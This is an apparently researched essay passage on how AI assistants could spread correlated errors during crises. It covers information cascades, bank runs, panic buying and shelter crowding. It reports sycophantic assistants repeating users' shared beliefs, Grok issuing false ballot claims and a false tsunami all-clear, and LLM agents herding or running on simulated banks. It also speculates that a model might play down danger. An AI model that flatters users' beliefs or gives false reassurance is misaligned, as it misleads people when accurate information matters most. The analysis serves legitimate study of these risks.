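Nobody has measured how accommodation affects a whole population in a crisis, so the next step is an inference from a simple model, which shows how similar an agreeable assistant's answers could become when its users share beliefs.

Suppose that an assistant repeats the user's belief in a fraction *s* of conversations, and otherwise answers without regard to it but endorses the rumour equally often overall. Then

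correlation between two users' answers = s² × correlation between their beliefs

The fraction is squared because both answers have to follow their users' beliefs. On an ordinary day, people bring unrelated worries to an assistant, so the correlation between their beliefs is close to zero, and the errors it makes by accommodating them are also mostly unrelated. One person gets support for a suspicion about a colleague and another for a bad investment. Each may suffer, but their mistakes do not combine into a larger problem.

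A rumour in a crisis changes the second term, the correlation between users' beliefs. If that correlation rises to 0.5 and *s* is 0.3, the correlation between answers is 0.045, which is enough to reduce a million answers to the equivalent of about 22 independent ones. This can happen without any change to the company's software, which may be why a fault that seems tolerable in ordinary use could become a correlated failure overnight.

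The spiraling model supports the same conclusion. Its users all start undecided, but a rumour shifts the starting point. With π again at 0.6 and a bot free to make things up, about 20% of users who start with a 40% belief in the rumour end up certain of it, compared with about 55% of those who start at 60%. A modest shift in belief, shared by everyone before the first question, thus greatly changes how many end up certain.

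After a disputed election, the same assistant might support one side's belief that officials stole it and the other side's belief that every complaint is a foreign invention. Errors would be positively correlated within each side and negatively correlated between them, so an auditor who averaged over all users could find a correlation near zero and miss the problem. The two sides would also find it harder to settle their argument by asking the assistant, since each could point to a reply in its favour.

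Some evidence of this comes from a less urgent subject, climate change. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, by the campaign group Global Witness (2025), describes how chatbots answered users with contrasting outlooks. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that Grok gave climate denial content to a persona it took to be anti-science. ChatGPT also recommended climate sceptics or deniers but attached a warning. Meta AI made similar recommendations to both personas, including official climate bodies, according to a copy of the findings published by Radio Free (2025). How much a chatbot's answers vary with the user's outlook evidently depends on the product and its settings.

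Several things could weaken the effect in a real crisis. The newest models may agree less, and the best ones in the Meta study hardly did. A prominent rumour also attracts corrections that a search can find. A shared belief may also be true, in which case an agreeable assistant gives millions of people a correct answer.

Researchers could test whether answers follow users' beliefs by asking several assistants the same question about an unfolding event in alarmed, dismissive and neutral wording. They would repeat the questions every hour from accounts with different stored profiles. If the inference is right, the answers will differ by wording and profile, most of all in the first hours, and converge as verified facts appear. If alarmed and dismissive users get the same answer from the start, the inference is wrong for that assistant, whatever its score on an ordinary sycophancy test. The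 false-premise audit of same-day news tested only part of this, because it did not compare users with opposite beliefs.

The companies could check their records to see whether people really bring the same belief. They could count how many questions about an event contained the rumour and how many were neutral, then see whether the wrong answers came mostly in response to the first group. If most frightened people ask only "Is the water safe?", the assistant has little to agree with, and a shared bad source would be the greater danger. OpenAI could also compare ChatGPT's answers to similar news questions before, during and after the weekend of April 26, 2025, when the assistant became more agreeable for all its users while most of the world's information stayed the same.

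## Can many separate conversations produce an information cascade?

A million people can get the same wrong answer in private without copying each other. People start copying when they can see what others did with their answers, for example when a neighbour loads the car or a relative forwards a screenshot. If enough people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, they are in an information cascade, and an early mistake can persist even though everyone is behaving sensibly.

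### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this process in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both models, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose people are deciding in turn whether a tsunami warning is still in force, and everyone starts out undecided. Each person has one piece of private evidence, such as a view of the harbour or a call from a cousin at the port, and this evidence is right 70% of the time. The first person follows their own evidence. The second person can infer that evidence from the first person's choice. If the second person's evidence agrees with it, they make the same choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person flips a coin.

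Suppose the first two people both stay at home, but the third has evidence that the warning is still in force. The first person's choice multiplies the odds that the warning is over by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The second person's choice counts for less because a coin may have settled it. After seeing the first person stay, the second would stay 85% of the time if the warning were over and 65% of the time if it were not, so this choice multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31. The third person's own evidence divides the odds by 2.33. That leaves odds of 1.31 to 1, or a 57% chance, that the warning is over, so the third person stays too.

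The fourth person knows that the third would have stayed regardless of the evidence, and so learns nothing from that choice. This leaves the fourth person, and everyone after them, in the same position as the third.

If the warning is still in force, the first two people both leave 59.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.85) and both stay 19.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.65). Otherwise their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade almost certainly forms eventually, and it is wrong in 19.5 out of every 79 cases, or about one in four. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of any size does only slightly better than one person alone. If a hundred people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

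The figure depends on how people break ties. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) considers the case where people with balanced evidence follow their own signal instead of flipping a coin. A cascade then begins when one choice leads by two, and the same 70% accurate signals produce a wrong cascade about 15.5% of the time.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns containing different mixes of balls. Each participant saw a private draw from one of the urns, publicly guessed which urn it was, and was paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to copy. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested in a further experiment whether people copied for the reasons the theory gives. They found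 little sign that they did, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better. People may therefore copy less than the theory predicts, which would let more of their evidence reach others.

### When everyone has the same answer

An assistant changes the model because many people's evidence now comes from one place. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, add a single AI verdict that everyone sees alongside their own impression and the judgements of earlier people. If the AI is right with probability α and a person's own impression with probability q, then

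weight of the AI's verdict, in private impressions = ln(α/(1 − α)) ÷ ln(q/(1 − q))

An AI that is right 80% of the time provides as much evidence as about 1.6 personal impressions that are each right 70% of the time. If the AI's evidence equals at least one such impression, the first person can follow it regardless of their own evidence. The second person learns nothing new from that choice and does the same, so nobody ever reveals their private evidence. The crowd is then right exactly as often as the AI, and everyone makes the same mistake if the AI is wrong in a crisis.

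If people treat the AI as slightly less reliable than their own evidence, the early ones still act on what they have seen. The crowd is then right 62% of the time when the AI is wrong, and 89% of the time when the AI is right. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, this mistrust reduces wrong cascades to about 17%, from 20% if everyone deferred to the AI. Deferring produces fewer wrong cascades only if the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. If amplifying a falsehood is five times as bad as missing a truth, that threshold rises to about 96%.

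A shared answer also makes agreement look more convincing than it is. Suppose ten people post that the warning is over. If each had separate evidence that was right 70% of the time, the odds in favour of the claim would be nearly 5,000 to 1. If all ten were repeating an answer from one assistant that is right 80% of the time, the odds would be only 4 to 1. A reader who sees the ten posts cannot tell which is the case.

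A reader who asks an assistant may not learn what evidence its answer is based on. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined Grok's replies to people who asked it to verify posts on X in January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of the replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models a group in which some people share one AI signal, others have independent evidence, and nobody can see who has which. People who choose later know that a run of identical choices may come from the shared signal, so they give the run less weight. When the AI is less accurate than independent evidence, a few AI users can make wrong cascades rarer, depending on how people settle ties, because this caution delays the cascade. Once more than half of people use the AI, wrong cascades become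 more common than they would be without it.

When the AI is much more accurate than people's own evidence, the chance of a wrong cascade equals the AI's error rate, however few people use it. At lower accuracy, improving the AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. For example, if each person's independent evidence is right 70% of the time and one person in ten uses the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by about three or four percentage points when the AI's accuracy rises past certain thresholds.

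In both models, every user gets the same answer, but real assistants' replies vary. This variation helps only if it reflects different evidence. If an assistant paraphrases one bad report in a thousand ways, or sometimes misreads it at random, its users have no more information about the warning than the report contained.

Lu and colleagues also checked their model against an earlier experiment with people. In each of 480 groups, 11 participants judged in turn whether a news story was true, after seeing the earlier participants' judgements. In two-thirds of the groups, they also saw an AI's verdict. The AI was right 75% of the time and unaided participants about 51.5%, so a fully rational participant would have given the AI's verdict as much weight as about 18 private impressions and always followed it.

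The average participant gave the AI's verdict only about half the weight of one private impression. But the verdict still counted for as much as three or four earlier participants' judgements, or about six if participants saw it before forming their own impression. A minority relied on the AI enough to start a cascade. When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its verdict were right well under half the time, while the groups without it were right about 54% of the time. One wrong verdict therefore misled whole groups, though far less completely than the theory predicts for rational people. The participants were judging news stories with a simple label attached, and a frightened person reading a fluent explanation might rely on the AI more.

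The company behind an assistant can also affect a cascade without publishing anything false. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a "planner", such as an AI system, that can pay to make each person's private information more precise. After two matching choices in the 70% example, with ties settled by people's own signals, the public belief that the choice is right is 84.5%. Evidence that is right 70% of the time cannot overcome that belief, but evidence that is right 90% of the time can, so a well-meaning planner could stop a cascade by giving the next person a better answer. A planner that wants people to make a particular choice sometimes makes their information less precise when opinion already leans toward that choice, so that they follow the crowd.

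Arghal and colleagues found that a planner can substantially raise or lower people's welfare even if it knows no more than they do and cannot lie or cherry-pick. The automated systems that decide whether an assistant searches the web make a similar trade-off between cost and precision. If a company limited searches to save money during a surge of questions, its users would get less precise answers just when a cascade was most likely to form, even without any intent to steer them.

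### Do AI systems follow the crowd?

An assistant that searches social media sees which claims are popular, so its own tendency to copy them matters too. Two large experiments give conflicting evidence.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. The researchers used 13 language models to simulate 168,480 listeners with different backgrounds and tastes. Each listener looked at the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some listeners saw no information about anyone else. Others saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and some of these also saw the songs ranked by popularity. The researchers ran each version with visible counts eight times per model, in separate "worlds" where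 every count started at zero.

All 13 models were more likely to recommend songs that were already popular. Songs that happened to do well early kept attracting recommendations, so different songs became the most popular in different worlds. When counts were visible, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from listeners' independent choices as people's choices had in the original experiment. When the list was also ranked, they moved about four times as far. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices had later moved back towards the songs that listeners preferred when choosing independently. The models' choices did not consistently move back, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero.

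More capable models herded less. With ranked lists, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as far from its independent choices. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The task also had no right answer and no reward for accuracy.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found much less herding. They gave four language models, including two versions of Claude, a trading task that 32 finance professionals had done in an earlier experiment. Each participant received a private signal about an asset's value and saw earlier trades before trading. The models traded on their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.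 Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their own signal, they traded against the crowd.

This independence was sometimes a mistake, because the models ignored useful information in earlier trades. When Hansen and Lee explained how to make optimal decisions, the models copied others more, though still not readily. Human associations, as well as calculation, influenced their decisions. They made very few rational trades when a red signal meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green signal meant that it probably wasn't.

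The two experiments may have had different results because the models had different amounts of information. Hansen and Lee gave each model a private signal and explained what it meant. The simulated listeners had to choose four songs from their titles alone, so the popularity counts were among the few clues they had. An assistant with an official alert in its search results is more like the trader, and one that finds only social media posts about an explosion ten minutes ago is more like the listener. If this is right, which nobody has tested directly, the same assistant could resist a rumour when good information exists and follow the crowd when it doesn't.

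Other research also makes it risky to assume that AI systems are naturally independent. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders showed many of the biases familiar from research on human investors, though it suggests that instructions can correct them. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that if AI agents deferred to each other more under stress, their errors would become correlated even if no outside event affected them all. But the paper's numbers are only illustrative, and neither the song experiment nor the trading experiment simulated an emergency.

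### From rumour to answer and back

Together, these mechanisms could form a loop. Somebody posts a rumour, and an assistant's search finds the post. The assistant repeats the rumour in an answer, and the user posts the answer as confirmation. Other people and other searches can then find that post.

AI assistants have certainly repeated false information from web pages, as when Grok picked up the invented name "Edward Crabtree" after the Bondi Beach attack.

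People have also shared an AI assistant's false answer widely on social media. Soon after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that it was too late to add a new candidate to the ballot in nine states. Screenshots of the claim received millions of views on X, and the office of Minnesota's secretary of state began receiving requests to check them, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In a letter quoted by Singh and Shah, five secretaries of state wrote that false information from the platform had affected their 37 million constituents. That figure is the number of people they serve, which is probably far more than the number who saw the claim.

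In the clearest example of the whole loop, a trivial one, Grok 4 took the surname "MechaHitler" from online jokes about Grok's earlier failure. No case involving a disaster rumour is as clearly documented.

The loop would have to keep reaching new people to become a cascade, but most of Grok's answers reach hardly anyone. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 public exchanges with Grok from March 7 to May 28, 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About four in five requests were replies within existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see them. In the data, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, though the true share was probably lower because a random sample of Grok's replies would have missed many repeat requests.

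This is good evidence that the typical answer doesn't spread, but a cascade needs only a few that do. If one reply in 10,000 got a million views, the median would still be 44, while the average would rise by about 100. The false ballot claim also spread through screenshots, which view counts for Grok's replies leave out.

Grok probably confirms or denies rumours more often than it starts them, since people who wanted to verify a post typically asked about six hours after it appeared. Grok usually replied in under three minutes, whereas the first community note that other users had rated helpful took a median of 21 hours to appear. Grok therefore often judges a rumour after it has begun to spread but before human fact-checkers do. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether it later received a helpful note, so these questions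 did not seem to prompt human corrections.

Even if most answers have few readers, people ask for a great many of them. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, examines English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. A later version of the study counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren. An earlier version, with a slightly higher count, found that these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

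People who used Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. These differences make it less likely that a single wrong answer will mislead everyone on X. But they could make errors more uniform within each party if its supporters mostly consult one chatbot and read each other's posts.

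In the later version of the study, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). The gap was wider in the earlier version, which used 100 posts, at 54.5% to 64.0%. The low agreement among fact-checkers suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge, so these figures are a poor guide to how often Grok would be wrong about a plain fact, such as whether a warning is in force.

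People change their minds in response to these answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, also part of *@Grok Is This True?*, chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, which did not happen with Perplexity. If correct answers can persuade people, wrong ones probably can too. The experiment did not track whether participants passed the answers on.

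Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so it doesn't simply confirm whatever people show it. The accuracy of these verdicts is uncertain, but when Wack and Warren rechecked some of them with Perplexity's model, it agreed with more than four in five of those it could resolve. If the verdicts are roughly right, people doubt accurate posts about as often as false ones. A loop could therefore also spread unjustified doubt, as happened after ChatGPT's mistake about the photograph of National Guard troops.

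Assistants can also influence what people post without answering questions about the news. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines social networks in which many people use the same language model to edit or add context to their messages. A slight bias in the model can grow as people exchange these messages and form opinions together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a slower loop, in which models learn people's beliefs from training data, reinforce them, and later learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. The paper found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in real usage data after new versions of GPT came out, which is consistent with such a loop but does not prove it. Retraining takes too long to matter in the first hours of a crisis, but an assistant that searches the web can find posts that assistants influenced minutes earlier.

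Each step of the fast loop has therefore happened at least once, and experiments show that a shared AI verdict can mislead a group. But the loop has kept reinforcing itself during a crisis only in models, with large numbers of people setting aside their own good evidence because of posts that all come from a few answers. Researchers could look for this in Grok's public replies on X, where Indicator already runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most fact-check requests. They could take a single false claim, record when each reply and repost appeared, and check whether later replies drew on posts that quoted earlier ones. Only OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT's private conversations.

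## Could assistants set off panic, bank runs or shortages?

Sociologists who study disasters have found that crowds rarely flee blindly and trample whoever is in the way, though many people expect a false alarm to cause this kind of panic. If crowds usually did behave like that, exaggerating a danger would be the worst mistake an assistant could make.

### Do people panic in disasters?

*Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, and on research from about three dozen countries. People in these disasters were frightened, but they hardly ever fled wildly or broke down. They looked for relatives and friends, and many went towards the damage to help. Panic flight happened occasionally, among small numbers of people and over short distances. It required an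 unusual combination of a sudden, direct threat to life in a confined space, a belief that escape was still possible, and no prospect of help from anyone nearby. A nightclub fire can produce all three conditions, but a county-wide flood seldom does.

Clarke concedes in *Panic* (2002) that nobody has good statistics on how rare panic is, because nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole. Drury, Carter and colleagues' review *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019) reports that some evacuations go badly because people act individually and fail to coordinate, but that survivors commonly help each other in many kinds of emergency.

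Reacting too late may well be a greater danger than panic. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. When staff told customers to leave, most queued calmly at two side exits, and the deaths occurred near those exits. Clarke argues that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

Officials who fear panic sometimes keep quiet about a danger. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern." *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* notes that event stewards and building managers use code words such as "Inspector Sands" to hide a fire from the public. But *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear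 Incident* warns that people may refuse to cooperate if they lack information, which produces the disorder that officials hoped to avoid. False reassurance can also reduce trust. After leaks of mustard gas and sarin from its stockpile, the US Army assured people that nobody nearby had been in danger, and Clarke reports that many no longer believed its promises.

An assistant could make the same mistake as these officials. Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in Britain and found that students, football stewards and other members of the public generally believed that crowds panic in emergencies. Police officers and civilian safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed on average. If this belief is equally common in training text, a model might learn to play down a danger to keep its user calm. This is only a guess, but developers could test it.

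False reassurance can be a worse error than a false alarm, as it could have been when Grok wrongly told people that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over. But false alarms also do harm, and a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail if enough depositors withdraw their money.

### Why a careful depositor might run

A run can happen without panic, because it can be sensible to hurry to withdraw, buy or leave when others are likely to do the same. In the standard theory of bank runs, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, the risk comes from a bank's basic business. The bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but makes loans that it cannot quickly sell at a good price, as Diamond explains in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007).

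Imagine a bank with 100 depositors who have each put in $1,000, all of which it has lent out. If the bank waits a year for the borrowers to repay, it will have $110,000 and can pay every depositor $1,100. If it has to sell all the loans today, it will raise only $60,000, which is enough to pay 60 of its 100 depositors. Each early withdrawal forces it to sell some loans cheaply and leaves less for everyone else. If *w* people withdraw today,

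amount for each person who waits = $110,000 × (1 − *w*/60) ÷ (100 − *w*)

| Depositors who withdraw today | Amount for each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,100 |
| 12 | $1,000 |
| 30 | $786 |
| 60 | $0 |

If nobody withdraws, waiting is the better choice. Once more than 12 people withdraw, those who wait get less than the $1,000 they could have taken today, so they have good reason to withdraw too. The first 60 in the queue get their money and the other 40 get nothing. Together the depositors are $50,000 worse off than if everyone had waited, although each of them acted sensibly. Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000), a reprint of the 1983 article, shows that ordinary deposit contracts have more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium, and that one of these is a run.

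Now suppose a rumour about the bank is spreading, and an assistant estimates a 20% chance that everyone else will run. A depositor who waits can expect $880, from an 80% chance of $1,100. One who withdraws can expect $920, because even in a run there is a 60% chance of getting to the counter in time. The prudent advice is to withdraw. But if the assistant gives that advice to all 100 depositors and they follow it, a run is certain and they receive $600 on average. Just 13 people following the advice would push the bank past its tipping point.

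A fact-checker who read the conversations afterwards might find no errors, since the bank did fail. The assistant's estimate was wrong only because it ignored the effect of its own advice.

Correlation between answers makes such a run much more likely. If each depositor has a 5% chance of getting an answer alarming enough to make them withdraw, about one scare in 700 pushes the bank past its tipping point when the answers are independent, compared with one in 20 when they all share a cause.

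Governments can prevent bank runs by insuring deposits and acting as a lender of last resort, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022). An insured depositor has no reason to join a run. In 2022 Britain protected deposits of up to £85,000 in full, according to Economics Observatory's *Banking crises*. The article also reports criticism that Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs has little basis in history and ignores shareholders' capital, which helps keep banks sound.

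For most savers, the useful answer to "Is my money safe?" is the current deposit insurance limit and whether their balance is below it. An assistant that reliably gave it could help stop a bank run without hiding anything.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the empty shelves

A modern bank run can be over before anyone corrects a rumour. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours from Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology and life science companies, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure adds that managers expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day. Together, the withdrawals would have drained about 85% of the bank's deposits. Earlier runs were slower. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. Continental Illinois lost 30% of its funding in 10 days, in the most severe pre-2022 run covered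 by the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*. Silicon Valley Bank closed about two days after announcing its troubles, roughly the time OpenAI took in 2025 to make its first correction to the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had good reason to worry. The bank had invested heavily in long-term securities, which fell in value as interest rates rose, and on March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Most of its deposits were also uninsured. The Federal Reserve attributes the speed of the run partly to social media and to "highly correlated withdrawals" by a close network of investors and technology firms. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, cite research that found run-like withdrawals at 22 banks that month. A small number of large depositors drove these withdrawals, and the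 banks tended to have weak finances.

This makes a rumour among millions of ordinary savers less likely to bring down a sound bank. A more plausible danger is that a few hundred finance directors, each with millions in uninsured deposits, ask the same assistant about the same weak bank on the same morning.

Shops can run out of goods in a similar way. In Britain, spending on staples such as pasta and tinned food peaked on March 14, 2020, at more than 80% above its average for January and February. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2020), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, examined the scanned purchases of 17,000 households and found that the main cause was many more households than usual buying these products. The amount they bought on each trip rose only slightly, although press reports had blamed a small number of greedy shoppers. A limit of two items per trip would have reduced the average increase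 in the 30 most affected categories from 44% to 34%, assuming nobody got round it.

The prospect of a lockdown gave people a reason to stock up, and so did knowing that others had the same reason. Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues (2022), in *Is it really "panic buying"?*, interviewed 23 people about their shopping that spring. Some had bought more to make fewer trips, and some because other people were stockpiling. Ntontis and colleagues argue that the term "panic buying" is misleading and that using it can encourage the behaviour it describes.

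Assistants could contribute to a shortage by giving reasonable advice. If ten in every hundred households buy pasta on an ordinary day, another eight are enough to raise sales by 80%. Advice such as "Pick up a few extra meals this week" could cause that increase if enough people asked on the same day. Even a truthful statement that others are stockpiling gives the user a reason to join in.

These shortages tend to be brief. *Reducing Panic Buying During Crisis Lockdowns* cites a finding that lockdown announcements in 54 countries set off bursts of buying that typically lasted 7 to 10 days. But poorer households had less chance to prepare. O'Connell and colleagues found that households in the highest socioeconomic group increased their purchases in the affected categories by 55%, compared with 30% in the lowest.

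### Experiments with artificial depositors

Retail investors increasingly use language models for financial advice, according to the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The article describes simulations in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund that, like a bank, could fail if too many of them left at once. Some used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best. The others were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation.

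The Q-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund was strong. Each default during training had lowered the value they assigned to staying, while withdrawing always brought a small, certain return. The language models never withdrew from a strong fund, but when its finances were middling, their decisions were unpredictable because identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do.

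This kind of disagreement offers only limited protection, since 13 withdrawals out of 100 would be enough to bring down the bank in the earlier example. It may also disappear when the models have more information. When each language model received a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's finances, the models' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. An assistant's search results could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test shared news.

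In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) put 15 copies of a language model in charge of deposits at a bank that would survive if they left the money there. Over 12 rounds, the copies could see the bank's overall finances but could not communicate. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of the simulations. It failed in all five runs with each of Claude Sonnet, GLM and two versions of GPT, but never with DeepSeek. If a bank's customers all relied on one assistant, the bank's safety might therefore depend heavily on which assistant they used.

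The design probably contributed to the high failure rate. In every round, each copy reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to draw its decision at random. A depositor who reported 5% each time would withdraw at some point in 46% of simulations that lasted all 12 rounds. Fu and colleagues had also chosen the bank's finances so that failure was a real possibility, which makes the result easier to reconcile with the ECB's finding about middling funds. But when they retested four of the models under more favourable conditions, the bank still survived only 3 times out of 20.

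The bank was much more likely to survive when depositors committed to staying. Its survival rate was 23% without commitments, 54% when it could pay depositors for a binding promise to stay, 71% when it asked for promises without paying, and 74% when depositors formed their own coalitions. Paying worked less well partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. Early commitments mattered most because they gave the remaining depositors evidence that others would stay. In a real scare, an assistant cannot bind anyone to a promise and seldom has reliable information about how many depositors are staying.

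Rajan and Ruaño used a language model to simulate human depositors who could read each other's posts on a social network. With the bank's finances held constant, more connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster. The risk that trouble at one bank would bring down another rose sharply once the rate of information spillover between their depositors reached about 10%. A popular assistant could link people who have no connection on social media, but the simulation did not include one.

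Good communication from a bank may slow a run. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, simulated depositors saw a viral post designed to cause alarm, and some also received a message from their bank. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurance substantially reduced their intention to withdraw. But a failing bank could send the same message, and an assistant that repeated it uncritically might persuade uninsured savers to leave their money there until it was too late to withdraw it.

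In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a poll of 500 UK residents who had seen AI-generated rumours about banks. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and another 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. The firms projected that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

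This poll is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. It measured what people said they would do, and some might have changed their minds after learning that their savings were insured. The firms projected that 1,000 adverts would make at least 405 people withdraw, which seems to assume that scrolling past an advert has much the same effect as reading the rumour in a survey. At the firms' average balance figure of £8,267, about 120,000 customers would have to move their money to shift £1 billion. The firms, which have a commercial interest in the subject, urged banks in their report to invest in disinformation specialists. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) lists the study as a hazard because it describes a possible harm and no actual run.

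The poll was about deliberate fakes on social media, so it does not show how savers would respond to an assistant. But the report also describes fake websites that imitate trusted news outlets. An assistant could repeat a rumour from one of these sites to a saver who asks whether it is true.

### When too many people get good advice

Assistants can also cause trouble when their users don't fear what others will do. Suppose 10,000 cars have to leave a town. The northern road takes half an hour to drive and can carry 2,000 cars an hour, while the southern road takes an hour and can carry 1,000. If assistants recommend the northern road to everyone because it is faster, the last car reaches safety after five and a half hours. If 7,000 cars go north and 3,000 go south, everyone is safe within four hours.

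Live traffic data would solve much of this problem, because an assistant could start recommending the southern road once the wait on the northern one reached half an hour. An assistant that relied on a map or an old news report would keep sending people north.

Overcrowding can kill people as well as delay them. In December 1979 about 8,000 people were waiting to enter a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, more than could safely wait outside the building's doors. After the doors opened, about 25 people fell and 11 died in the crush. Witnesses saw little panic, and some concertgoers formed a human cordon to protect those who had fallen. But the people behind kept pushing because they did not know what was happening at the front, according to Clarke. A crowd that went to a small shelter on the advice of several assistants could be just as badly informed.

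Most shelter-finding apps direct people to the nearest shelter without considering how many others are going there. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat* describes a chatbot that tries to avoid this problem during floods. It uses flood predictions and demographic information to estimate where people will go, including people whose behaviour it cannot observe. It then recommends a shelter to each user by weighing distance against expected crowding across the whole network.

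Suppose that 900 people need shelter, the nearest building has 400 places, and two others have 300 each. If everybody goes to the nearest one, it has to turn 500 people away. If a chatbot picks a building for each person at random, in proportion to its capacity, all three have enough room about 97% of the time. Giving people different answers helps when they need a shelter, but an assistant should give everyone the same answer about whether a warning is in force.

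Randomly assigning people to shelters would make some travel further than necessary for the benefit of others. A family that passes a half-empty shelter on its way to a distant one may stop trusting the chatbot and ignore its next piece of advice. Random assignment would also be unsuitable for people who cannot walk far or whose route is flooded, so a real system needs some information about its users and the roads.

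CrisisChat is still a prototype, and its developers are looking for more funding. They hope to let users send photographs and reports of blocked roads, which the system would check before passing them to emergency managers. Even a finished version could direct only the people who used it. If ChatGPT and Gemini sent everyone else to the nearest shelter, CrisisChat would have to predict how quickly that shelter would fill and send its own users somewhere else.

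## What happens when official information changes or is disputed?

One warning centre decides whether a tsunami warning is in force, so an assistant that repeats the centre's latest bulletin might be a few minutes behind but will seldom be wrong about the warning. Authorities can't settle every question in a crisis this way. A health agency decides what its advice on masks is, but it can't decide whether masks stop a virus. Election officials set the deadline for returning a ballot, but the votes determine who won, and a dishonest authority can certify someone who lost.

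"Follow the official source" is a good rule for deadlines and evacuation orders. It is less reliable for a new disease or a disputed count, because the official answer may change, conflict with another official answer, or be false.

### When health authorities change their advice

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so we can only infer what assistants would have told people at the start of COVID-19. Today's assistants would probably have rejected some of the rumours easily. In April 2020 people in Britain set fire to phone masts after hearing that 5G signals caused the disease. In Iran hundreds died of methanol poisoning, many after hearing that alcohol would protect them. No health authority supported either claim, so an assistant that deferred to any health authority would have given the right answer.

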